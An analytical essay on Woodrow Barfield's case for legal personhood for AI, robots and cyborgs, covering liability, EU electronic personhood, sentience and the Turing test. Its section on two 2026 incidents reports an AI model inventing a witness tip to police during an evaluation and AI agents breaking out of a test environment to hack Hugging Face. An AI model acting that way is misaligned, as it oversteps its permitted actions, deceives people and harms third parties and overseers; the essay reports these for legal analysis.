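# Woodrow Barfield on legal personhood and rights for AI, robots and cyborgs

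## Who Barfield is and what he means by person, robot and cyborg

Woodrow Barfield is an engineer and lawyer who writes about the legal status of intelligent machines and of people with technology built into their bodies. In *Cyber-Humans* (2015), his main book on the subject, he argues that the law will eventually have to recognise intelligent machines as legal persons. He also argues that people are becoming more like machines as implants and prostheses replace parts of their bodies, so legislatures will have to settle what rights humans, enhanced humans and machines hold against one another.

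### From wearable computers to law

In the mid-1980s Barfield was a graduate student in industrial engineering at Purdue University, where he worked on making computers easier to use. He shared an office with students who were designing fully automated systems. In the preface to *Cyber-Humans*, he recalls that most engineers of the time saw technology as a tool that serves people, and he thinks most still do. He gave up that view, and much of the book argues against it.

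After his doctorate, Barfield took a faculty post in engineering and headed a laboratory that designed wearable computers and sensors. He edited *Virtual Environments and Advanced Interface Design* (1995) with Thomas Furness and *Fundamentals of Wearable Computers and Augmented Reality* (2001) with Thomas Caudell. In "Computing Under the Skin", a chapter in the second book, he and two colleagues argued for implants that would repair, replace and enhance damaged parts of the body. By his own account, he later grew interested in how technology and policy fit together, wrote papers on intellectual property and on human rights for artificial intelligence, and went to law school because of those papers. He earned a law degree at the University of North Carolina and then a master's in intellectual property law and policy at the University of Washington.

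In 2005 Barfield published "Issues of Law for Software Agents Within Virtual Environments" in the journal *Presence*. That November he finished a draft of *Intellectual Property Rights in Virtual Environments* (2005), which the Akron Law Review published the next year. It asks whether avatars, the figures that represent people in a virtual world and that software can also run, should have rights separate from their owners'. Barfield (2006) doubted that lawyers could keep considering only the owner's rights once avatars produced works without human input. He considered applying the copyright rule on "works made for hire", under which an employer counts as the author of what an employee creates, and then asked why an avatar that counted as an employee should not have rights of its own. He also gave a blunter reason for granting rights to intelligent entities: "if for no other reason than they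 could then be regulated." This reason rests entirely on human interests and doesn't depend on what a machine feels.

Barfield published *Cyber-Humans* in 2015. He returned to avatars in *The law of virtual reality and increasingly smart virtual avatars*, a chapter written with Alexander Williams. Another chapter, *Cyber-Humans and Robotics*, appears in a volume that also covers the European Union's AI Act. It repeats the view from the 2015 book that people with AI-enabled implants are starting to compute and reason more like machines, while robots are starting to reason and interact more like people.

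### Persons, natural and legal

A legal person is any entity that the law treats as able to hold rights or duties. A natural person is a human being in that capacity. Corporations are artificial legal persons. Barfield often uses "legal person" only for the artificial kind, in contrast to "natural person", which can confuse a reader who expects the wider sense. When he asks whether a machine could be a legal person, he at first has in mind something like a corporation's status.

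Legal persons do not all have the same rights. A corporation can own property, sign contracts, pay taxes, sue and be sued, but it cannot vote or hold public office. Barfield's example is the Nineteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids denying the vote on grounds of sex and applies only to natural persons. A legislature could therefore make a machine a person for some purposes and not for others. Barfield writes on page 25, "New categories of personhood are matters of decision, not discovery", and points out that women, children and slaves have all at times counted as property.

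A legislature that can make a company a legal person can do the same for a robot, but the corporate precedent gives Barfield little more than that possibility. People own and run companies, and corporate personhood is a convenient way for them to act together. An autonomous machine may have nobody behind it in that sense, so the reasons for incorporating a business do not apply to it without further argument.

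Legal personhood matters because only a person can have a right to enforce in a lawsuit, owe damages, or own money to pay them. If someone smashes a robot, its owner can sue over damaged property, but the robot cannot sue. If a robot injures someone, the victim has to find a person to sue. In the preface, Barfield contrasts the robot with Steve Mann, a Toronto engineering professor who has worn computers for decades. Mann was assaulted in a Paris restaurant in 2012 and, as a natural person, could bring a claim himself. Barfield bases his argument from liability on a prediction, on page 66, that without personhood for machines there will be harms for which no legal person is responsible.

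The law professor Lawrence Solum had raised the question for AI before Barfield did. *From Deep Blue to Deep Learning*, an essay in the Georgetown Law Technology Review, recounts how Solum explored it in 1992 in "Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences". He asked whether an artificial intelligence could serve as a trustee, holding and managing property for someone else's benefit. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against personhood for AI, traces his framing to Christopher Stone, who proposed legal rights for trees and rivers in 1972. It also notes that Solum too looked to the corporation as a possible justification.

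Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, observes that arguments for AI legal personality usually present it as a useful device, like the corporation, but often also assume that a machine indistinguishable from a human deserves a human's status. Barfield openly uses both kinds of reason. His liability argument treats personhood as a device, while his interest in machines that claim to be sentient concerns what the machine itself might be owed. A delivery robot with no inner life might qualify only on the first ground, because it could usefully carry insurance, and a sentient program that never injures anybody might qualify only on the second.

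### Bionic human, cyborg, android

Barfield defines his terms on pages 3 to 9. A bionic human is a person enhanced by mechanical or biological means. In a cyborg, technology also aids the person's computational processes, with the aim of exceeding current human sensory and cognitive abilities. The word joins "cybernetics" and "organism", and Barfield credits it to Manfred Clynes, who used it in 1960 for humans adapted to survive in space. An android is a robot designed to look human. On page 8 Barfield places these on a continuum of intelligent beings that runs from human through bionic human, cyborg, android, robot and software bot to machine.

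Four ordinary cases show how well the scheme works.

Barfield offers the heart pacemaker as a typical example of what might make someone a cyborg, because the wearer depends on a device whose computing is essential. A pacemaker restores a normal heartbeat without giving the wearer new powers, so the wearer ought to be bionic rather than a cyborg. But the example fits the looser definition he gives a page earlier, under which any human-machine combination counts if devices aid or control some of its physiological and intellectual processes.

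Cochlear implants turn sound into electrical signals for the auditory nerve. Their users could be called cyborgs, because the implants compute and serve a sense, or bionic, because the implants aim only at ordinary hearing. Barfield mentions the implants on page 6 while counting bionic people, but on page 50 he calls Michael Chorost, a writer who hears through an implanted computer, a cyborg.

A carbon-fibre running leg has no processor, so its user should count as bionic rather than as a cyborg. But on page 7 Barfield calls such an athlete "the 'cyborg'", in inverted commas, when he describes rivals' complaints about an unfair advantage.

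An android is a humanoid robot. The word "continuum" obscures a break between cyborgs and androids. Unlike an android, a cyborg began as a human being, however much technology it carries. The steps along the continuum also measure different things. From human to cyborg, the scale tracks how much technology a body contains and what that technology does. An android differs from other robots only in looks, and a robot differs from a software bot in having a body. A highly intelligent program with no body is therefore further from the human end than an unintelligent robot with a convincing human face.

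Most of Barfield's examples fit a reading of "cyborg" as a person whose computational, sensory or mental processes are aided by technology worn on or built into the body. The number of people who qualify depends on how strictly the terms are defined. He estimates that there are hundreds of millions of bionic people if taking medicine is enough, and millions if mechanical parts are required, with one estimate of about 25 million in the United States alone. If a cyborg must have an artificially enhanced or replaced brain function, there were only thousands in 2015. He grants that most people use "bionic" and "cyborg" interchangeably, but thinks the degree of enhancement could matter in law, for instance in deciding who counts as disabled.

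He does try to measure that degree. On page 19 he proposes a "cyborgness" score, C = m/h, where m is the number of machine parts and h the number of human parts. An artificial hip then counts for as much as a brain implant, so on the next page he replaces the count with information:

C = Σ (mᵢ / hᵢ)

Here mᵢ and hᵢ stand for the information, in bits, that individual machine and body parts transmit. Barfield admits that nobody knows these values for most of the body, and he calls the simple ratio simplistic. A worse problem is that the second formula, as written, doesn't give the brain's processing the heavy weight he says it does. Suppose an ear implant transmits a thousand times what the damaged ear still can, and the brain is untouched. The ear adds 1,000 to the score and the brain adds zero, so the wearer counts as overwhelmingly machine. Dividing total machine information by total human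 information would give the weighting he wants. But the score would still be undefined for an android, which has no human parts to divide by, so it could not place humans and robots on one scale.

### The forecasts and the doubters

Writing in 2015, Barfield says that machines may match humans in intelligence and motor skills within 20 to 30 years, or between 2035 and 2045 (p. 74). He thinks the Singularity is inevitable. This is the predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and keeps improving itself. He also expects a machine to claim by the end of the century that it is conscious and alive, and he thinks this matters more than the Singularity.

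AI systems in December 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have settled famous open problems in mathematics. They can therefore do some intellectual work well before the dates Barfield gives, although his definition of intelligence also includes perception and movement at human levels of skill. These achievements don't show whether any machine is conscious.

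His confidence rests on exponential growth in computing. He cites an estimate that simulating a human brain would take at least 36.8 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second) and 3.2 petabytes of memory, and notes that supercomputers had already reached the petaflop range. For the software, he borrows a calculation from the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The human genome has three billion base pairs, or about 800 million bytes, which compress to 50 million. About half of those concern the brain, and 25 million bytes is roughly a million lines of code. Barfield thinks the figure looks low, but says even 100 million lines would only be a matter of time.

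The calculation is weaker than he allows. A genome holds instructions for growing a brain, but an adult's knowledge depends on connections shaped by years of learning, as he acknowledges on the next page. A million lines might at best describe how to build a newborn's brain, and somebody would still have to simulate its growth and learning.

On the first page of chapter 1, Barfield calls a future merger between humans and machines gradual and inevitable, and expects it this century or early in the next. In chapter 8 he explains why people would merge. He says they will have until about 2050 to enjoy working alongside intelligent machines, and after that those who have not merged with them will be "inconsequential and surpassed". He defines merging as equipping people with technology that takes body and mind beyond their current capabilities. A few people have already begun to merge in that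 sense, so the prediction is almost certain to come true. Keeping pace with a superintelligent machine would take far more than that, and the book offers much less evidence that people will manage it.

Barfield reports his opponents' views. The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis holds that no engineering can reproduce the brain because the brain is not computable. Barfield counters with Kurzweil's theory of the neocortex and remarks that Nicolelis's own work on brain-computer interfaces is helping to bring the merger about. It may be, but connecting a brain to a computer is different from building a brain out of one. The physicist Roger Penrose argued in the 1980s that parts of intelligence and consciousness are not algorithmic. Barfield answers that computing power has doubled about 20 times since then and that neural networks offer another route. This misses the objection, because a neural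 network on a digital computer still runs an algorithm. His reply to the physicist Lee Smolin is stronger. Smolin asked for evidence that a computer can make choices its programmer had not listed, and Barfield replies that genetic algorithms and deep learning already produce solutions their programmers did not know.

Barfield disagrees with the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, about how soon machines will have intentions of their own. Brooks agrees that people and machines are growing more alike. But in remarks from an online discussion that Barfield quotes on page 280, he calls it a mistake to expect malevolent AI within the next few hundred years. He says people who expect it confuse real progress in one aspect of AI with the far harder task of building a machine with its own intentions. Barfield concedes that AI did not form its own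 intent at the time he was writing, but insists that intent is "right around the corner". He adds that even if he is off by a century or two, that is still around the corner in geological time.

With a margin that wide, Barfield and Brooks barely disagree about dates, yet on the next page Barfield wants the legal questions debated and resolved within one to two decades. The forecast alone doesn't justify that deadline. He has a better argument on page 28, where he supposes that the predictions are wrong and machines never become conscious or reach human-level intelligence. Even then, he argues, doctors will keep fitting people with artificial parts and software agents will keep making contracts for their principals, so courts will face questions about both.

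## Legal personhood as an answer to harm caused by autonomous machines

Barfield's main practical reason for making machines legal persons is that they will hurt people. He argues this in three places in *Cyber-Humans* (pp. 42–43, 66–67 and 281–282) without ever setting the argument out in full. It has four steps:

1. Machines that learn will do things that nobody programmed them to do.
2. When such a machine causes harm, existing law will sometimes find no person responsible.
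3. Some person ought to be responsible.
4. Legislatures will therefore have to make the machine itself a legal person, which a victim can sue.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of case a "responsibility gap" in 2004. Barfield concludes on page 66 that personhood "will eventually have to be granted to our intelligent creations".

The claim about learning is the easiest to accept, since genetic algorithms and deep learning already produce solutions that their programmers did not foresee. Barfield borrows the roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh's example of a robot that lives with its owner and learns from her. After a few years, its behaviour depends on both its original code and everything it has learned since, so if it injures someone, neither the programmer nor the owner chose the particular movement that caused the injury.

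Either may still be responsible. An employer usually has to pay if an employee driving a van carelessly for work knocks down a cyclist, even though the employer didn't choose how the van moved. Barfield therefore has to show that the existing rules fail for machines, and he considers three sets of rules.

### Product liability, agency and animals

Under product liability, a person injured by a defective product can claim against the businesses that made and sold it, often without proving that they were careless. On page 67, Barfield lists manufacturers, importers, wholesalers, retailers, repairers, installers, inspectors, programmers and certifiers as possible defendants. Even with so many defendants, he worries that nobody will be responsible, because they will have a good defence. The manufacturer will say that the robot was sound when it left the factory and has since reprogrammed itself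 or been reprogrammed by its new owner. Barfield imagines a sentient robot here, but the maker of any machine that keeps learning after it is sold could use the same defence.

The European Union has since closed most of that loophole. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, counts software, including AI systems, as a product. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after the sale. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively hard to prove, the victim need only show that one is likely. Manufacturers can generally still avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific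 knowledge of the time, a defence that the maker of a learning robot would surely try.

The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it doesn't help a business that loses money on a bad contract. For contracts, Barfield looks to the law of agency, under which one person, the principal, authorises another, the agent, to make legal commitments on the principal's behalf. The agent must act carefully, avoid conflicts of interest and stay within the authority the principal gave. An agent who exceeds that authority is generally personally liable. Barfield notes that software can already bind a principal to a contract, and he expects agency law to cover intelligent machines too.

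The rule about exceeding authority is harder to apply to software. Suppose a company tells a purchasing program to spend at most 1,000 euros and the program orders goods for 50,000. If a human buyer had done this, a seller who could not hold the company to the order could sue the buyer, but nobody can sue the program. A court could instead hold the company to whatever its software orders, on the ground that the company chose to use it and could have capped its spending. *Machines Without Principals*, an article on liability rules for AI, describes current law in much this way, with machines treated as agents or instruments of the people and companies with legal capacity who answer for them. The article expresses doubt that the existing rules will be adequate once machines are fully autonomous.

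Barfield's third comparison is with animals. In the United Kingdom and other common-law countries, he writes, a keeper who negligently fails to control an animal is liable for the damage it does. He thinks the comparison will fail because machines will become smarter than animals and will be independent of people in different ways. He leaves out a stricter rule in England, where the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species is liable for the damage it does however careful the keeper was. The law is thus stricter for keepers of animals that are harder to control. If robots are harder to control than dangerous animals, this precedent supports strict liability for their keepers.

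Lawyers disagree about how much of a problem is left. Casey (2020), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, rejects the common view that robots pose formidable challenges to the law of negligence and defective design. *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?*, an article on AI-based robots, is closer to Barfield. It finds that the present rules fit badly, but it proposes further duties of care that people would owe.

Barfield himself reports two American aviation cases in which judges adapted negligence law to a capable machine. In Wells v. U.S. (1981), the court inferred negligence partly because a pilot had switched from autopilot to manual control in a crisis. In Klein v. U.S. (1975), the court said the pilot did not have to land on autopilot, but treated his failure to do so as evidence that he had not taken due care. Both courts changed what they expected of the pilot and did not need to treat the autopilot as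 a party. The cases only partly answer Barfield, because each had a pilot at the controls.

### Blame and payment

Barfield reports that Nourbakhsh asks whether the programmer, the owner or the artificial intelligence would be "to blame" if the home robot hurt someone. Nourbakhsh thinks it would be difficult to divide responsibility among them under existing law. Many legal systems already deal with this problem by letting the victim collect the whole sum from any one of the responsible parties, who then argue among themselves about shares.

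Sometimes, though, a robot puts a visitor in hospital even when the programmer tested it properly and the owner followed the manual. Whether anyone is responsible then depends on whether "responsible" means deserving blame or having to pay. Strict liability doesn't require a finding of blame, so a legislature can make the owner or the manufacturer pay. Making the robot a legal person wouldn't provide someone to blame, because a robot that cannot understand that it has done wrong is no more blameworthy with legal status than without it. A conscious machine might be blameworthy, but because of its consciousness rather than its legal status.

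Barfield also assumes that some person must answer for every harm, which the law doesn't generally require. If a careful driver has an unforeseeable heart attack and hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian may well have no claim. Barfield would have to explain why accidents with machines are different. One good explanation is that owners and manufacturers choose to put these machines among other people and benefit from doing so, but that is a reason for the owners and manufacturers to pay, rather than the machines.

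### Machines that pay their own debts

Barfield describes, as an interim measure, an idea from Curtis Karnow, a California judge and the author of *Future Codes* (1997). Karnow argued that many areas of law have no suitable test for a computer's actions when it solves problems in ways its programmer did not anticipate. He proposed a legal entity called an "electronic persona", modeled on corporations and agents, with its own rights and duties.

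Comparing machines to companies can bring in rights as well as liability. Barfield then mentions that companies can invoke the right to free expression under the European Convention on Human Rights, and that a machine may want the same right. A legislature that only wanted machines to be able to be sued and pay damages would have to exclude other rights explicitly.

The bank account is the harder part, because a victim can't collect a judgment from a machine with no money. Barfield argues on page 67 that machines with personhood could sell their services, compete in the stock market and buy insurance, and so build up the funds to pay for damage. He says this is not far-fetched, since bots already make the majority of stock-market trades. But those bots trade with their firms' money and the firms keep the profits, so their trading is no reason to expect that an owner would let a machine keep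 what it earns.

In a hypothetical case, a home robot has learned from its owner to carry pans of boiling water quickly through the kitchen door. It runs into a visitor and causes an injury that costs 100,000 euros. If 50,000 of these robots are in use and one in 10,000 has an equally costly accident each year, there are five accidents a year, costing 500,000 euros in total, or 10 euros per robot.

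If the manufacturer is liable, it pays the visitor 100,000 euros and can recover the money by charging each customer about 10 euros more for every year of expected use. But the visitor may struggle to win the lawsuit. Barfield fears that the court could decide that the robot was not defective and the owner was not careless, which would leave the visitor with nothing.

Compulsory insurance would avoid it, and the robot would still be property. The law could require each owner to buy a policy that pays for any injury the robot causes, whoever was at fault. The premium would be 10 euros a year plus the insurer's costs and profit, perhaps 14 euros in all. The visitor would receive 100,000 euros without proving a defect, and the insurer could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

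Suppose instead that the robot is an electronic person and is solely liable. It has 5,000 euros from cleaning for the neighbours. The visitor collects that and is still owed 95,000 euros. If the robot can save 10 euros a day, it will need 26 years to pay the rest, while the owner and the manufacturer owe nothing. A legislature could prevent this by requiring the robot to carry insurance or by keeping the manufacturer liable alongside it. The visitor would then receive the full sum, but the insurer or manufacturer could have paid it without the robot being a person.

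Critics of electronic personhood have concentrated on this shortfall. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people could use artificial persons to shield themselves from liability, and that victims would struggle to hold such persons to account. They thought these problems outweighed anything that personhood for machines was likely to protect. Oxford Law Blogs' *Robot Liability* (2018) likewise objects, on behalf of accident victims, that separate legal status for robots would shield manufacturers and users. It also holds that legal status depends on function rather than on a robot's intelligence or moral qualities. Barfield could agree, since he has called personhood a matter of decision. The disagreement is over whether granting personhood would help victims. On the numbers above, it would help them only if the legislature also added another measure, which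 would have been enough without personhood.

Barfield's argument is stronger where there is no owner or manufacturer to sue. An example would be a free program, written by volunteers, that rents its own servers with money it earns online. The European directive doesn't apply to open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and the volunteers may be impossible to trace. The program's earnings might then be the only money available to compensate a victim, and giving the program some legal status could help a court reach it. This case is much rarer than the home robot, and Barfield doesn't use it.

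### The European Parliament's electronic persons

In February 2017, two years after *Cyber-Humans* came out, the European Parliament took up a similar idea. It passed a resolution asking the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to study several ways to handle liability for robots. Paragraph 59(f) suggested that, in the long run, at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become electronic persons "responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The status might also apply where robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties.

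The resolution was non-legislative, as Zevenbergen (2018) points out, so it created no such status. It also contained more conventional options, which according to Out-Law News included strict liability and a "risk management" approach that would place liability on whoever was best able to reduce the risk.

Delcker reported in *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'* that supporters of electronic personality included some manufacturers. Supporters said it would put robots on a par with corporations, with individual insurance and liability for damage, and would not let them marry or claim human rights. Manufacturers may have had good reasons for this view, but they would also gain most if liability moved from the maker to the machine.

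The opposition was broad. *European civil law rules in robotics*, a study for the Parliament, has a section headed "Incongruity of establishing robots as liable legal persons". In April 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and other fields signed an open letter urging the Commission not to create the status. Zevenbergen and colleagues set out five conditions for AI personhood (technological, economic, legal, moral and social) and found that AI had not met them and was unlikely to do so soon. Out-Law News quotes a more philosophical objection, that personhood for a thing without life or consciousness would demote humankind to the rank of a machine. This objection is weaker, because companies also lack life and consciousness, and their legal personality has not demoted humans.

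The Commission never proposed electronic personhood. In October 2020 the Parliament itself rejected the idea, stating in a resolution on AI liability that AI systems have no legal personality. The EU later revised its product liability rules instead.

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI by statute. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also denies personhood to animals and features of the environment, and Utah followed in 2024. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that Representative Adrielle Camuel is introducing a bill in Kentucky under which AI could be neither a person nor a shield from criminal liability. Legislatures can repeal their own statutes, so these measures don't refute a prediction about what will "eventually" happen. But the Kentucky bill treats AI personhood as a way for people to avoid responsibility,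 which is the opposite of what Barfield wants it for.

Ugo Pagallo, an Italian legal philosopher, takes a position between Barfield's and a flat refusal of personhood. His book *The Law of Robots* (2013) distinguishes between robots as tools and robots as proper agents in law. Barfield calls this distinction a temporary solution that accelerating technology will overtake (p. 66). Pagallo has since rejected full personhood for robots for the foreseeable future, but he leaves room for them to be accountable in contracts and business. His precedent is Roman law, under which a slave was not a legal person but could trade with a fund that the master set aside, and creditors could claim against that fund.

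This would suit the purchasing program well. The company could set aside 20,000 euros for it, and sellers could check the balance before accepting an order. The same arrangement would do little for the visitor in the kitchen, who never agreed to deal with the robot and had no chance to ask how much money it had.

Barfield and Pagallo later edited a research handbook on the law of artificial intelligence together (2018) and co-wrote an introduction to the subject (2020). Barfield's own 2018 article on liability for robots reviews product liability and negligence as ways of allocating it, then discusses other approaches. He writes that it "may be difficult" to determine who is at fault, which is a milder diagnosis than in *Cyber-Humans*, where he foresaw harms for which no legal person would be responsible. If the problem is that fault is hard to establish, better records or a presumption in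 the victim's favour might be enough. In the closing pages of the 2015 book, Barfield was already less specific than on page 66. He asked legislators to apportion liability "to the responsible entity", which strict liability for owners would do.

### Two incidents in 2026

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a police site that collects information about killings. The model filled in the form there and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions,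 which barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data or sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms.

The first step of Barfield's argument fits this case well, since nobody told the model to make up a witness. The second step doesn't fit, because the police held the company responsible at once and told it to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic described the tip in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), and Fortune reports that the company is changing its training. If someone had suffered a loss, a court could have asked whether Anthropic should have forbidden the model to submit forms on real websites, which is an ordinary negligence question.

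At first, neither Anthropic nor the police knew about the tip. Anthropic found it only on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police, whose site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, called the delay unacceptable. Personhood for Claude would not have sped any of this up, though a duty on companies to log and check what their models do online might have. The case is an easy test of liability because the tip did little damage and the company came forward.

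A harder test is under way in California. In the same summer, AI agents made by OpenAI broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A legal nonprofit sued OpenAI in September, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). California brought its own suit in November (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

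The nonprofit suing OpenAI relies on a state law, in force since 1 January 2026, that bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from pleading that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the law. It removes the defence that Barfield expected manufacturers to use and keeps the human or corporate defendant in court, though defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

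The nonprofit's claim rests on the state's computer-crime statute. Barfield cites the same part of the penal code on page 282, where he wonders whether it could protect an artificial brain from intruders. In this case the AI agents were the intruders. The statute applies to someone who "knowingly" gains access without permission. OpenAI calls the nonprofit's suit completely without merit. Perhaps no one at the company knew what the agents were doing, and the law against the autonomy defence doesn't specify whose knowledge counts. If the court requires that a human knew, the statute will have a responsibility gap of the kind Barfield described. The legislature could close it by making companies strictly liable for break-ins by their agents, without making the agents legal persons.

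## Sentience, equality and constitutional rights for machines

Under the liability argument, machines would become legal persons for the sake of the people they injure. In *Cyber-Humans*, Barfield gives other reasons for giving them personhood, which would apply even if no machine ever hurt anyone. A machine might be conscious, it might function just as an enhanced human does, or it might turn against people who refuse it rights. These reasons can favour quite different machines, and he doesn't say which should take priority when they conflict.

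### Claiming, seeming and being

On page 45, Barfield writes that he would have no problem pulling the plug on a machine that was smarter than him but clearly not conscious. He would find it difficult if the machine convinced him that it was conscious and no threat to humanity, and he compares the choice to the debate about the death penalty. Many people would agree that consciousness matters more here than intelligence, since a mouse can suffer and a chess program can't, however well it plays.

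Barfield describes sentience as the stage at which a machine "claims to be conscious and alive", but it is easy to make a machine claim this. A programmer can make a pocket calculator display the words "I am conscious". Language models learn from huge amounts of text in which people describe their feelings, and a developer can train a model to say that it has feelings or to deny it, so neither answer is good evidence of whether it does.

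A machine can seem conscious without being conscious, as one of Barfield's examples shows. Leonardo, a robot that Cynthia Breazeal built at MIT, changed its facial expression and turned its head towards people who spoke. People who met it felt that it was conscious at some level, although Barfield says on page 26 that it clearly wasn't aware of its own existence. His rule for unplugging machines would protect a persuasive robot that feels nothing, and it would let someone switch off a conscious machine that had no means of expressing itself. He could reply that people have no better way to judge one another. But people share a biology, so it is reasonable to infer that another person who winces is in pain. A wince isn't good evidence of pain in a machine trained to imitate people, because the machine would wince whether or not it felt any.

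Birhane and van Dijk (2020), in *Robot Rights?*, don't discuss Barfield, but they offer an answer to anyone whom a robot has convinced that it is sentient. They use Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which volunteers believed they were giving painful electric shocks to another person, who was an actor. The volunteers' distress was real, and one later checked the death notices in the local paper, but the actor received no shocks. They argue that a robot that simulates pain is in the actor's position, so cruelty to it may damage the cruel person or society but does the robot no injustice.

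The analogy shows why being convinced isn't enough, but it doesn't show that machines feel nothing. Milgram knew that no current reached the actor, and nobody has such direct knowledge of whether a machine has experiences. To conclude that machines feel nothing, Birhane and van Dijk rely on the philosophical view that being human means having a lived, bodily experience within a social world, and that artefacts such as a blind person's cane extend that life without having one of their own. They concede that robot rights make sense if a human is only a complicated arrangement of physical processes. Barfield comes close to that view of humans on page 80, where he describes the mind as largely an emergent property of information processing by neurons. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that silicon processing the same information would be conscious too.

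*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public. The median researcher put the chance that AI systems with subjective experience will exist by 2034 at 25 per cent, and by 2100 at 70 per cent. The public's medians were 30 and 60 per cent. These are opinions, and AI researchers aren't necessarily experts on consciousness, but the figures make Barfield's question hard to dismiss as science fiction. More respondents supported than opposed welfare protections for AI systems with subjective experience, though support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment.

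Animals, too, gain few legal rights from being sentient. Barfield points out on page 74 that chimpanzees have brains structured much like ours but almost no individual rights in most jurisdictions. There are exceptions, such as Sandra, an orangutan whom an Argentine judge recognised as a non-human person in 2015, in a case brought by an association of animal-rights lawyers. New Zealand went further in 2017 and made the Whanganui River a legal person, with guardians to act for it, although nobody supposes that the river has experiences as an orangutan does.

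Joshua Gellers, a political scientist, bases his defence of robot rights on precedents like these. In *Rights for Robots*, he uses animal law and the rights of nature to work out which kinds of personhood a nonhuman entity might qualify for, and applies the result to animal-like companion robots and humanoid sex robots. His approach avoids making rights depend entirely on an inner life that no one can inspect. This fits Barfield's remark on page 25 that legal personhood "makes no claim about morality, sentience or vitality". The river, though, is a weak precedent for a robot. Its status protects an ecosystem and honours the Māori people's relationship with it, and a legislature would need a comparable reason to appoint guardians for a mass-produced companion.

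### Passing for human

At the end of the book, Barfield suggests a more formal criterion for granting personhood. An AI with human-like abilities that claims to be sentient might lack constitutional liberties, he writes, so the United States may need an amendment granting personhood to an AI that "passes the Turing or other relevant test" (p. 284). In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and the machine does well if the judge can't reliably tell which is which.

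Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California San Diego, published the results of such a test in 2025. Students and paid online participants each held two text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a program, and after five minutes said which they thought was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of human, participants picked it 73 per cent of the time, more often than they picked the real person. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1, given the same instructions, 56 per cent of the time, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time.

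If the amendment had been in force with this version of the test, GPT-4.5 would have met that part of its conditions in 2025. But without the instructions to play a character, the same model scored only 36 per cent. It would be strange for constitutional rights to depend on whether a model had been given such instructions. The test also rewards deception, since even a sentient AI would fail if it truthfully said it was a machine.

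The words "or other relevant test" allow for a better test, such as a longer examination or an inspection of the machine's internal workings, but Barfield doesn't specify one. Earlier, on page 25, he wrote that a legislature can grant personhood regardless of whether an entity could pass for human, which is hard to reconcile with using Turing's test at all.

Ohio's House Bill 469, by contrast, would deny AI systems any form of legal personality and declare that the law may not consider them conscious, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026), a white paper from the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank. A legislature can withhold legal status, but it can't decide by vote whether a machine has experiences, because that is a question of fact.

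### Equal treatment for androids

Barfield's argument from equality begins with people who have implants. On pages 4 and 5 he reports the view that enhancement will spread gradually, so that later generations will regard cyborgs as human and cyborgs will inherit today's human rights. He then imagines androids that look and function like cyborgs, and asks whether they shouldn't have the same rights. He cites a web page by FIDIS, a European research network on identity, for much of this scenario, and leaves the question to public debate. On page 266 he argues more firmly that a person doesn't have to be a biological human with DNA to receive rights.

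The argument fails because cyborgs' rights don't come from how they function. A woman with a retinal implant had her rights before the operation, and she would keep them if the implant failed and she lost some of her sight. An android that matches her performance therefore has not yet matched whatever gives her those rights.

Barfield could answer that favouring humans just for being human is a prejudice. He would then have to name a better basis for rights and show that androids have it. The obvious candidate is sentience, which brings back the problem of detecting it. Equality would still matter if people knew that an android could suffer, because a metal body would be a poor reason to ignore its suffering.

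Even a sentient android would differ from a cyborg in ways that matter for particular rights. On page 24, Barfield asks whether intelligent robots could vote. A cyborg citizen has one vote, but if each android also had one, a company could copy its software into a million bodies before an election and gain a million votes. A right not to suffer cruelty doesn't raise this problem, so giving androids and cyborgs the same set of rights is the wrong goal.

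The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees equal protection of the laws to any "person", but Barfield acknowledges on page 264 that androids don't count as natural persons. An android could therefore demand equal treatment only after being recognized as a legal person.

Barfield compares machines with women and slaves, whom the law once counted as property. Birhane and van Dijk argue that such comparisons dehumanise people who were treated as instruments, rather than raising the status of robots. Past injustice to people also doesn't prove that excluding machines is the same sort of mistake. Enslaved people were plainly human beings with lives of their own even while the law denied it, whereas it is disputed whether machines have such lives at all.

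### Copyright and speech for an artificial brain

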